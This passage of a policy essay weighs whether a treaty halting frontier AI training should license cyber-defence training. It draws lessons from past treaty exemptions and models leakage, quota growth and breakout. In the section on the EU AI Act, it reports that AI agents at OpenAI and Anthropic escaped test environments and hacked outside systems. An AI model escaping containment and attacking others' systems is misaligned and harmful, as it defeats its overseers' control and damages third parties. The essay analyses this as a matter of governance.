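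Los Alamos proposed much smaller experiments. It would fire the explosive around a core with too little nuclear material for a chain reaction, then add slightly more material each time until a faint reaction appeared. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, told President Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved, and the laboratory received word that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

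Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest release in the first few months was about a thousandth of a pound. In June 1961 one experiment reached four-tenths of a pound, roughly 400 times as much but still under the limit.

The work led to a safer version of one weapon. When an American bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in two of its four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the risk of a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times higher without the change. They were writing for Los Alamos and thought test bans were dangerous for countries that relied on nuclear weapons, so they had reason to stress the benefits.

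They also report that the programme, which was exempted as safety work, had the side effect of restoring some of the skills the United States needed to resume full testing quickly. The United States did resume quickly after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961.

The permitted size nearly grew in the late 1970s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a full test ban. American officials decided that the ban should allow similar experiments of up to 100 pounds, 250 times the largest release at Los Alamos.

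Negotiators faced the same choice again in the 1990s. The United States first wanted to permit nuclear tests with yields of up to about four pounds of TNT, while France wanted a limit of at least 100 tons. In August 1995 President Clinton chose a limit of zero. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, had concluded that tests as small as four pounds would add little to confidence in existing weapons. Scientists could also study weapons with computer models and experiments too small to sustain a chain reaction.

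The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but still isn't in force, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Choosing zero ended the bargaining over what yield to permit, but the limit is hard to enforce because outside monitors can't reliably detect an explosion equivalent to a few pounds of TNT. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero limit.

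### Nerve agents for testing protective equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets states make small amounts of the chemicals it is meant to keep out of war, for example so that an army can test its gas masks against real nerve agent. The strictest rules cover Schedule 1 chemicals, which include sarin and VX. According to the UK government (2016), these have little or no use for purposes the treaty permits.

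The Chemical Weapons Convention's permitted purposes are research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. Protective work must be "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals" or chemical weapons, according to the treaty text published by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. A dishonest state could stretch that definition, but the treaty also limits how much of the chemicals a state can make and where it can make them.

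A state may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for these purposes at any time. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* adds that it may send them only to another party, which can't pass them on. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* sets out the limits on production:

| Where | Purposes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One main small-scale facility | All four | The state's one-tonne ceiling |
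| One other facility | Protection | 10 kg a year |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each |
| Laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g a year each |

The main facility also can't use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres, so it could not quickly make enough for a war.

Each state approves its own facilities, but it must declare the larger ones to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty and may inspect any declared facility. Only the small laboratories in the last row don't have to be declared.

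The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for Schedule 1 chemicals is small compared with the stockpiles the treaty abolished. States declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them under inspection in 2023. If all 193 parties held the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that each is allowed, the total would be less than 0.3 percent of that. States can keep their production figures confidential, so outsiders may not know the actual amounts.

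The worst known violations happened outside the exemption. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and international investigators found that its government used sarin in 2017. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that wasn't yet on Schedule 1. The parties added Novichoks to the list in 2019, and the OPCW (2020) explained that existing declaration rules would apply to them. The caps had kept declared work small but couldn't limit a programme that a state hid.

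### Whales killed for research

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) agreed to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. But the 1946 treaty that created the commission lets any government give its citizens permits to kill whales for scientific research, under whatever conditions it "thinks fit". A scientific committee comments on each plan but can't refuse it.

Japan had seldom used this right before. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* counts 840 whales killed under Japanese permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. The annual figures in the IWC's *Total catches* add up to about 17,600 whales between 1987 and 2019, or roughly 550 a year. The rule on permits stayed the same. Japan had given up its objection to the moratorium and could no longer hunt commercially, but permit holders could still sell the meat.

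| Year in which the season began | Whales killed under Japanese research permits |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 273 |
| 1995 | 540 |
| 2005 | 1,243 |
| 2010 | 445 |
| 2014 | 196 |
| 2018 | 640 |

Protesters' ships disrupted several Antarctic seasons after 2005, which explains part of the fall. Iceland, Norway and South Korea also issued research permits after the moratorium, but their whalers killed only about 920 whales under those permits. The rule was the same for everyone, so the difference probably came from how much each government wanted to keep whaling and by what legal route. Norway, for example, had kept its objection to the moratorium, so it could hunt commercially.

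In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, Japan's second Antarctic whale research programme. The Court's summary of the judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), explains that a state's own view of its programme can't settle whether the whales are killed for science. The judges considered whether JARPA II involved scientific research and whether its design was reasonable for its stated aims. They did not try to work out what individual officials had wanted.

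The Court accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific and that researchers could collect some of the data only by killing whales. But Japan's catches fell far short of its targets. It planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Over seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and its yearly minke catch fell as low as 103, yet it never changed its aims or targets. The programme had no end date. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales and led to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed its stated objectives. By 12 votes to 4, the Court ruled that the permits weren't for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

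Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. It then started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese body that ran the research. Japan caught between 333 and 335 in each of the four seasons that followed. The judgment led Japan to cut its planned minke catch by about 60 percent, but the government could still issue permits to itself.

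In 2018 the IWC refused to lift its ban on commercial whaling, and Japan left the following year. Japan gave up its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where it killed 307 whales in 2020, less than half the number it killed under research permits in 2018. It later added fin whales to the hunt, and ABC News' *Fresh fin whale meat is auctioned for the first time in decades* lists quotas that total 439 whales of four species. The research exemption had therefore allowed more killing than the commercial hunt that followed, although it may also have kept Japan in the treaty for three decades.

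### Two exemptions for one pesticide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and stored crops, but it also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects that layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. The parties can grant a critical-use exemption where users have no feasible alternative.

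A government applying for the exemption must show that methyl bromide isn't available from existing stocks and have a plan for moving users to alternatives. A committee of experts reviews the application and can recommend a smaller amount or ask for more evidence. All the parties then decide, usually for one year at a time. The tonnages come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), except for the 2025 figure, which is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

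| Year of use | Critical-use exemptions approved, in tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 |
| 2017 | 290 |
| 2022 | 43.6 |
| 2024 | 3.86 |
| 2025 | 2.85 |

That is a fall of more than 99.9 percent in twenty years, but the first exemptions were generous even though they needed outside approval. Governments asked for 18,704 tonnes for 2005, in more than 140 applications, and the parties approved 86 percent of that amount. The United States received 9,553 tonnes, about 37 percent of what it had used in 1991, the treaty's baseline year. American companies held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than the American exemption, though the panel points out that such stocks are private property and may not be available to the farmers who need them.

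The exemption for methyl bromide, a fumigant, shrank because users had to justify it again every year while alternatives improved. Canada was the last country to receive one, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Growers elsewhere had switched to other fumigants, but the island's government wouldn't accept those because it feared they would contaminate the groundwater. Canada still cut its request by 26 percent for 2025 and aimed to stop asking by 2026.

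Another exemption for the same gas under the same treaty has not dwindled. Countries may use unlimited methyl bromide to treat goods for quarantine and before shipment, for example to kill insects in timber, and no other party has to approve the amount. The Ozone Secretariat reports that 39 parties used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the amount exempted for critical uses that year.

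How a country describes its use of methyl bromide can determine whether it has broken the treaty's rules. Sri Lanka's first report for 2024 appeared to show use that the treaty forbids. After Sri Lanka confirmed that the gas was for quarantine and pre-shipment, the Secretariat's figure for its controlled consumption, which excludes those uses, fell to zero. The correction may well be right, but the amount of gas was the same before and after it.

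The comparison between the two exemptions is imperfect. Many importing countries require treatment with methyl bromide, so exporters can't switch to another method on their own the way strawberry growers often can.

### Research on more dangerous viruses

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), mentions recent safety incidents at government laboratories. The government wanted time to weigh the risks and benefits of this research. The pause applied only to federal money, but the government asked other researchers to stop voluntarily.

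The head of a funding agency could make an exception if the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The agency that had chosen to fund a project therefore also decided whether the project was urgent enough to continue.

NIH, the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might have to stop, according to ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH's director later gave the total as 21, of which 10 received exceptions and could continue. The first search was broad, and some of the experiments had a clear medical use, such as adapting MERS to mice so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs. Exempting nearly half of the projects therefore isn't proof of favouritism.

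Other work continued because officials decided that the pause didn't apply to it. In 2016 NIH let the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance continue a project on bat coronaviruses, on condition that it stopped if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The project needed no exception, so counting exceptions can make a pause look stricter than it was.

The funding pause for gain-of-function research had no fixed end date. It lasted until 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists only four projects that went through this review while the framework was active. The pause had stopped two of them, and their money had gone to safer research in the meantime.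 The low number might reflect a narrower definition of dangerous work, or researchers might have stopped proposing it.

### The EU's exemption for AI research

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI without halting training. Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Developers need no approval to use the exemption, and it has no limit on computing power, model capability or time before release. Nobody publishes how much testing depends on it.

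Developers using the exemption must still obey other EU law, and it doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The second restriction became important in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* described questions from the European Commission about how both companies contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that, because of the research exemption, the law didn't cover such testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

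The lawyers' argument has some support in the text. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Nobody at OpenAI intended to test agents on Hugging Face's systems, and breaking into that company wasn't the agents' intended purpose. Read literally, the law would withdraw the exemption from a careful trial on outside systems but not from an accidental attack on them.

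The Commission could reply that an attack on another company isn't research, testing or development, even if it began during a test. This reading fits the law's purpose better, because the case for leaving research alone is much weaker once the research harms people outside the laboratory. It would also give developers a reason to isolate their tests more securely. But the exemption would then depend on how an experiment turned out, so a developer couldn't be sure beforehand that its test was exempt. As of December 2026, neither the Commission nor a court has settled the dispute.

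### What the small exemptions had in common

The table treats the two methyl bromide exemptions separately because they worked so differently.

| Exemption | Who approved it | Numerical cap | Expiry | Substitutes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear experiments | The US president | One pound of nuclear energy each | None set | Few until the 1990s | At least 35 experiments, none known to exceed the cap |
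| Schedule 1 chemicals | Each state, with outside inspection | One tonne per state | None | Partial | Under 0.3 percent of former stocks at most |
| Research whaling | Each state | Only the state's own targets | Yearly permits, but no end to the programme | Partial | About 17,600 whales for Japan |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | All parties | Yes, in tonnes | Usually one year | Improved steadily | 16,050 tonnes, falling to 2.85 |
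| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Each state | None | None | Limited by import rules | About 8,000 tonnes in 2024 |
| Virus research | The funding agency | None | None set | Varied by project | 10 of 21 projects |
| AI research in the EU | Nobody | None | At release | Isolated testing | Unknown |

The feature most closely linked to a small exemption is a numerical cap that users couldn't raise themselves. Eisenhower approved the hydronuclear experiments on the basis of a one-pound limit, the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the limit for nerve agents, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol vote on critical uses of methyl bromide. Japan set its own whaling targets, and its target for Antarctic minke whales rose from about 330 a year to 440 and then, under JARPA II, to as many as 935.

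Outside approval matters less than one might expect. The nuclear experiments and the nerve agent work both stayed small even though each state approved its own. For nerve agents, outsiders set the cap and inspected the facilities, which may have been enough to keep the work small.

Expiry dates helped only where someone other than the government seeking the exemption could refuse to renew it. Japan's whaling permits had to be reissued every year, but the Japanese government, which wanted the whaling to continue, made that decision itself. A country seeking an exemption for methyl bromide had to explain why alternatives still didn't work, and its application went to experts and then to the other parties to the Montreal Protocol.

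Exempted uses seem to end sooner when governments have to consider substitutes. Japan could have used biopsies and satellite tags for some of its whale research, but the International Court of Justice found no sign that it had studied whether they could replace some of the killing. Farmers gave up methyl bromide faster, partly because their governments had to report on alternatives to get more of it.

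### How far six cases can support a lesson

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, because four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways and most of those combinations never occur here. The exemptions' sizes are given in pounds, tonnes, whales and projects, so nobody can rank them on one scale. All six cases have good public records, so the sample leaves out any exemption whose abuse has stayed secret.

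Cause and effect may also be reversed, because governments accept a tight cap more easily on something they no longer want much. Most armies had lost interest in nerve agents by the 1990s, whereas Japan's government still supported its whalers. A tight cap on whaling might only have made Japan leave the treaty earlier.

Changes within a single case are better evidence, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Japan's research catch rose about twentyfold under an unchanged rule once the moratorium had closed the commercial route, which suggests that demand moves to whatever the ban still allows. The Court's judgment then led Japan to cut its Antarctic target sharply, although the demand remained. This is strong evidence against trusting an uncapped exemption that its user grants to itself, but weaker evidence that a cap and outside review would keep a cyber exemption small. The first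 methyl bromide exemptions passed an outside review and were still very large.

The most successful caps also depended on limiting physical substances that can be weighed and are used up. Inspectors can weigh sarin, and a farmer who uses methyl bromide has to obtain more. An AI model isn't used up and can be copied, so a limit of 3×10^23 FLOP would restrict how much training a developer could do, but not how often somebody copied the finished model.

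The one-pound limit at Los Alamos applied to each experiment, but not to how often designers could use the results. A licensed model is more like the knowledge gained from those experiments than the nuclear material used in them, because it too can be reused. A licence for the flaw-finding run could use the yearly renewal and outside approval of the methyl bromide system, but it would need separate rules for copies of the model.

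## Would the exemption empty the halt?

The developer's run of 3×10^23 FLOP couldn't undo a halt by itself, because it would use only a tenth of the computing that trained DeepSeek-V3, but many licensed runs together might. An exemption would empty the halt if AI in general kept improving at close to its old pace while the agreement formally stayed in force, or if the exemption left some state ready to race ahead at short notice.

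The exemption could undermine the halt in five ways. Defensive training could also improve models' other abilities. Developers could relabel other projects as defensive, governments could keep raising the permitted amount of training, and other industries could win exemptions of their own. Licensed teams could keep themselves and their computers ready to resume the halted training if the agreement failed.

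### How much progress would leak through?

Suppose licensed training takes up a share q of the effort that developers put into AI before the halt. Suppose also that a unit of licensed effort advances general capability s times as much as a unit of ordinary effort once did. AI in general then keeps improving at q × s of its former pace:

progress during the halt = length of the halt × q × s

| Share of former effort (q) | Spillover (s) | Pace of general progress | Former progress that ten years of halt would allow |
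|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 18 days |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% | 1 year |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% | 3 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 48% | 4.8 years |

Inspectors would measure spillover by dividing a run's gain in general capability by its gain in flaw-finding. This equals the s in the formula only if licensed effort improves flaw-finding as fast as ordinary effort improved AI in general before the halt, and specialised training may well be faster. For example, a run that gained 12 months in flaw-finding and 3 in general capability would have a measured spillover of 0.25. But if the same effort would have produced only 6 months of general progress before the halt, s should be 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5.

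A q of 0.2 would mean a very large programme. If developers had been using 10^27 FLOP a year for training (an invented round number), a fifth of that would be enough for about 670 runs a year of the size the developer wants. But measuring q by computing alone can understate it, because researchers matter too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If 500 of them moved to licensed cyber projects, a tenth of that workforce would still be training models, however few chips they used.

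Spillover would therefore make the halt ineffective only if both q and s were large. To guard against this, licences would cap the general capability that all licensed runs may add, and inspectors would enforce the cap by testing checkpoints.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes constant returns, so a fifth of the effort brings a fifth of the progress. Returns may diminish instead, because people with fewer resources try their best ideas first. If progress rose with the square root of effort, a q of 0.2 would keep 45 percent of the former pace before spillover, and ten years of halt would allow 2.2 years of progress instead of one. With q at 0.6 and s at 0.8, the same ten years would allow 6.2 years of progress. But if the big advances come only from very large runs, hundreds of small ones would add less than the formula predicts.

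It also assumes steady progress, but a licensed team could discover something like the transformer, which Scher and colleagues count as about two years of ordinary progress in a single step. It also leaves out progress made without a licence, such as through secret projects and better harnesses.

Finally, it treats s as fixed, although s could rise if the licensed model helped people do AI research. Amodei has proposed a partial remedy for ordinary development, under which developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who quotes the proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Neither writer discusses cyber licences, but such a licence could go further and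 forbid the licensee to use its model for AI research at all. The rule would suit a cyber licence well because patching software doesn't require designing other models.

### A published estimate of leakage

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains the closest published parallel to this calculation. It considers a rule requiring AI companies to spend 70 percent of their computing on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would also advance capability as much as another 5 percent of computing would.

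For safety research, q is 0.25 and s is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2. This value of s is an assumption in a forecast, and nobody has measured it. It may also be higher or lower for cyber training. Still, even this modest spillover would double the effort going into capability, from 5 percent to 10.

Because the right number is so uncertain, the project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Negotiators could set the first cyber quota the same way, by assuming that s is 1. That assumption is a better starting point than a spillover estimate from the companies that want the licences. At a q of 0.05, ten years of halt would allow at most six months of progress at the former rate if returns were constant. Negotiators could raise the quota later if tests showed that s was lower.

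### Relabelled projects

Relabelling other training as defensive would make the halt ineffective if a licence were valuable for reasons unrelated to defence and inspectors couldn't tell which projects were defensive. Both conditions seem likely unless the licence's terms prevent them. A company that wanted a better programming model could say it was training a model to write patches, which would be partly true. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have the same trouble with safety research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects will probably mix safety with capability.

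In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) examines how governments might decide when to relax a limit on training. Finke expects that organisations with money at stake would work hard to satisfy any such condition, whatever its intended purpose. Other organisations might work equally hard to keep the limit in place after it had stopped being useful. Finke doesn't discuss cyber licences, but they would create the same incentive to satisfy the conditions, because doing so would also unlock training.

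Relabelling does more damage than its share of projects suggests, because it raises q and s together. If genuine cyber training has a q of 0.05 and an s of 0.3, it allows progress at 1.5 percent of the former pace, or less than two months' worth in ten years. If general programming projects with a q of 0.15 and an s of 0.9 are also licensed as cyber training, they add another 13.5 percentage points, and the ten-year total rises to a year and a half.

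The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used the safety allowance to make its models more capable would then pay for the work but share the benefits with every competitor. Publication wouldn't suit cyber training because it would give attackers the exploits in the grading program and give secret projects any better training methods.

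A licence could also remove the profit by forbidding the licensee to sell the finished model, use it for ordinary programming or train other models on its answers. Companies that wanted a better commercial product would then have no reason to apply, and the restrictions would take little from those that wanted to patch software. The rule wouldn't deter a government that wanted general capability for its own use, so inspectors would still have to check the training tasks.

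### Rising quotas

Quotas would grow if the people who benefited from them could also produce the evidence for raising them. For example, a licensee could point to a longer list of unpatched flaws to justify a higher quota, even though its own model had found most of them.

Attacks would be the most persuasive evidence for a bigger training quota. Finke considers a rule that would let governments relax their limits after a period without AI incidents, and warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. With cyber licences, governments that wanted looser limits would be the ones to gain from incidents, because every attack on a hospital would strengthen the case for more defensive training. Such a government could benefit from exaggerating an attack or failing to stop one. The parties should therefore not tie the quota to the number of attacks. They could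 instead require evidence that existing models had missed the flaws the attackers used, and that maintainers could have patched those flaws in time.

Small yearly increases in the quota would add up. If q started at 0.05 and grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach 0.26 in the tenth year. With s at 0.5, the ten years would allow nearly eight months of progress at the former rate, instead of the three months allowed if q stayed at 0.05. This estimate excludes gains from more efficient training, which would make each FLOP more valuable.

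Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting increase. This would stop one country from raising its own quota, as Japan did with its whaling targets, but it wouldn't help if both wanted more, because each could accept the other's increase in exchange for its own. A safer rule would shrink the quota every year unless all the parties voted to keep it, so that the other states could block a bargain between the two biggest.

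Renewal dates create another difficulty. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to expire can use the time beforehand to prepare, and that when the date is fixed, everyone knows when to lobby. Staggering the renewal dates would spread out the lobbying, but the parties would then face it all year. A single date for all licences seems better, because the parties could see how much the licences would allow in total before voting on any of them.

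### Equal treatment for other industries

Cyber defence wouldn't be the only field with a good case for exemption. The MIRI draft already names medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it encourages research on drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes moving resources away from dangerous kinds of automated AI research once that research passes a risk threshold. Some would go to new applications of AI and some to "boosting societal resilience". Many projects besides cyber defence would fit under resilience.

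For this to empty the halt, several industries would have to win exemptions, and their models would have to share enough skills with general AI. The leaks simply add together. The figures in this example are invented:

| Exemption | q | s | Share of former pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Medical research | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
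| Industrial software | 0.10 | 0.8 | 8.0% |
| Total | 0.25 | | 13.5% |

Ten years of the halt would allow about as much progress as 16 months did before it, and industrial software would account for well over half of that progress. A government that reviewed each application separately might approve all four.

The remedy is a single budget for all exemptions, measured in general AI progress. If the parties allowed a total of 5 percent of the former pace, industrial software couldn't have an exemption of that size even if no other industry had one. Existing licensees would also have a reason to oppose new licences, since each one would leave less for them. But the budget might not favour cyber defence. Patching software draws on the same programming skill as building AI, so a car company might be able to show lower spillover and claim a larger share of the training.

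### Breakout

Spillover, relabelling and growth would weaken the halt gradually, while a breakout would end it quickly. In a breakout, a state would leave or break the agreement and reach a forbidden capability before others could respond. The exemption would contribute to this only if the licensed teams and computers shortened the time the state needed to reach that capability.

The licensed computers would probably weaken the halt less than people fear. At the speed given in the MIRI draft, a licensed cluster of 1,024 H100 chips could pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 11 days. But it would need more than nine years for a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish that run in about five weeks at the same efficiency.

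Most of the breakout danger therefore comes from chips that the halt would leave in place anyway. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they think monitoring can make the chips safe enough to keep, although they say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. Article VI also lets the Executive Council limit how many new chips the world makes each year, so that nobody can stockpile them.

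A licence would leave its holder better prepared to run large training jobs, because its staff would have stayed in practice while researchers elsewhere moved to other work. They would have tested code and the fast cables that inspectors keep out of other data centres. They might also have years of stored training tasks. The AI Futures Project makes a related point that companies could generate data during a temporary pause and train on it later.

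The licence could reduce each of these advantages. It could cap the number of chips and fast cables at the site, require the licensee to delete training tasks it no longer needed, and forbid it from designing larger runs. Staff are harder to control. Governments could rotate them into other jobs, but each new team would then learn to train models, which would spread the skill. A better option would be to keep one small team and monitor where its members go when they leave, as the draft proposes for former AI researchers.

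Withdrawal needs its own rule. Article XV would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers may fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

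Finke recommends only four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a state outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up, the parties would need to be free of the agreement by the time that state had built a data centre for them. The shorter period protects a state that fears outsiders, but gives everyone else less time to react if that state is the danger. Under either rule, a cyber licence should end on the day the licensee's government gives notice, and inspectors should withdraw their part of the decryption key at once.

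A finished flaw-finding model would help a state that left the halt most with attack. The state could use the model immediately, perhaps against the data centres of the countries trying to stop it, while it would need time to train a more general model.

### States that might refuse a halt without an exemption

The strongest argument for an exemption is that the halt may fail without one. A halt works only if states take part, and a state that fears cyberattack might not accept a rule that stops it from improving its defences.

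A government could refuse to join the halt because some of its enemies might be outside the agreement and still training models, and no treaty would bind criminals. Fudan University's account of a report by Anthropic notes that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety goals. A government could reason the same way and conclude that others should stop first.

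A state could join the halt and cheat, because a run of 3×10^23 FLOP on 1,024 chips is small enough for inspectors to miss in a large data centre. If a state believed that its power grid depended on better defensive tools, a ban might only move the training to a secret site, with no cap, no inspectors and no duty to report the flaws it found.

A country could also join the agreement and later leave. Article XV allows withdrawal when extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. A crippling attack by a state outside the agreement could plausibly qualify. Other states might follow, and every state that left could resume all kinds of training.

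On this view, an exemption that allows a year of progress in a decade is a small concession for preventing ten years of it. Scher and colleagues give a rough sense of how much participation matters. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt between only those two countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

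But they expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and supervised access to AI chips, and by imposing sanctions if necessary, rather than by granting exemptions. Lifland favours stopping AI research as soon as possible, before negotiating, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Although Lifland doesn't say so, it seems to follow that an early American exemption for cyber training could weaken that signal, because Chinese officials would see the most militarily useful training continue.

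Amodei would regulate AI development rather than halt it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants mandatory tests for cyber and other serious risks, with more aggressive rules later if AI becomes more of a threat. A state under that system could keep improving its defences without an exemption. His view supports the claim that governments won't give up AI's benefits, but it gives no reason to think that one narrow licence would persuade them to accept a full halt.

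Critics of any pause doubt that states would comply, with or without an exemption. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), which studies how governments and companies run the internet, argues that major powers wouldn't trust one another enough to stop and wouldn't willingly let rivals inspect their most advanced software. It adds that each would have a strong incentive to defect and that nobody could force a large state to comply. If IGP is right, an exemption might remove one reason to defect, but it would make inspection more intrusive because foreign officials would have to examine a country's best cyber tools. IGP's argument is about pauses in general, so applying it to licences is an inference.

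### Two states decide whether to license

A small example can test the argument. States A and B have joined a halt that allows cyber licences, and each decides whether to grant one. Granting a licence gives a state 3 points, because its own software becomes safer. Each licence also takes 1 point from both states, because it weakens the halt. A state that grants a licence therefore gains 2 points overall from it, while the other state loses 1.

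Suppose first that the two states are rivals and neither controls what the other does with its model. Each licence then lowers the other state's total by 4 points because of the threat of attack. The first number in each cell is A's total and the second is B's.

| Rivals | B doesn't license | B licenses |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't license | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| A licenses | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

A and B each gain 2 points by licensing, whatever the other does. Both therefore license and end with −3, when they would have had 0 if neither had licensed. If leaving the agreement is worth −2 to each state, the exemption drives both out. A ban would be better for both, but only if inspectors could enforce it, because each would still be tempted to train in secret.

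Now suppose the licences require prompt disclosure and joint control of the weights. The threat of attack between the two states disappears, and each gains 1 point from the flaws the other's model finds in software they share. But a third country outside the agreement is attacking both, so each loses 3 points whatever they choose.

| Outside attacker | B doesn't license | B licenses |
|---|---|---|
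| A doesn't license | −3, −3 | −3, −1 |
| A licenses | −1, −3 | −1, −1 |

Without licences, both states get −3 by staying and would rather leave for −2. With a licence each, both get −1 and stay. If only A had a licence, B would still leave, so licensing one country wouldn't save the agreement.

The numbers are invented, and real governments would disagree about all of them. But the example shows that the participation argument holds only if states fear outsiders more than each other and the licence conditions make each state's training safe for the others. If states mainly fear each other, as the United States and China probably would, a loosely controlled exemption would make the agreement less stable.

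### How much would participation have to improve?

The leak and the gain in participation can go into one calculation. Let p₀ be the chance that the halt holds without an exemption and p₁ the chance that it holds with one. If a halt that fails allows progress at the full former pace from the start, an exemption lowers the expected amount of progress when:

p₁ × (1 − q × s) > p₀

Suppose the halt has a 60 percent chance of holding without an exemption. If licensed training lets AI development continue at 10 percent of its former pace, the exemption must raise that chance above 67 percent to do more good than harm. It might plausibly achieve this modest increase by easing states' fear of cyberattack. If development continues at 48 percent of its former pace, the required chance is 115 percent, which is impossible, so the exemption would do more harm than good even if it persuaded every state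 to join and stay.

No state has ever had to make this choice, so any figure for p₀ or p₁ is a guess. The calculation also leaves out the value of better patches and the danger of the licensed models themselves. It does show that the participation argument can justify only a small exemption, unless the halt would very probably fail without a large one.

### Disputes over what the licence allows

Even a small exemption would produce borderline cases, and the parties would need a way to settle them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan has no such procedure. The plan explains in detail how the United States and China would see each other's computing and how each could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. But it barely explains how they would decide what to prohibit while the deal was still in force.

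The essay takes its example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning new skills after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives way. The critic objects that an agreement should limit this kind of bargaining, and that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes. The critic also doubts that China would feel it needed the deal, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and ahead in many other industries.

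One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that openness and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. That may be true of AI policy as a whole, but this approach suits cyber licences poorly because the two governments would have to decide repeatedly whether a set of training tasks was defensive, and each would suspect the other of wanting weapons.

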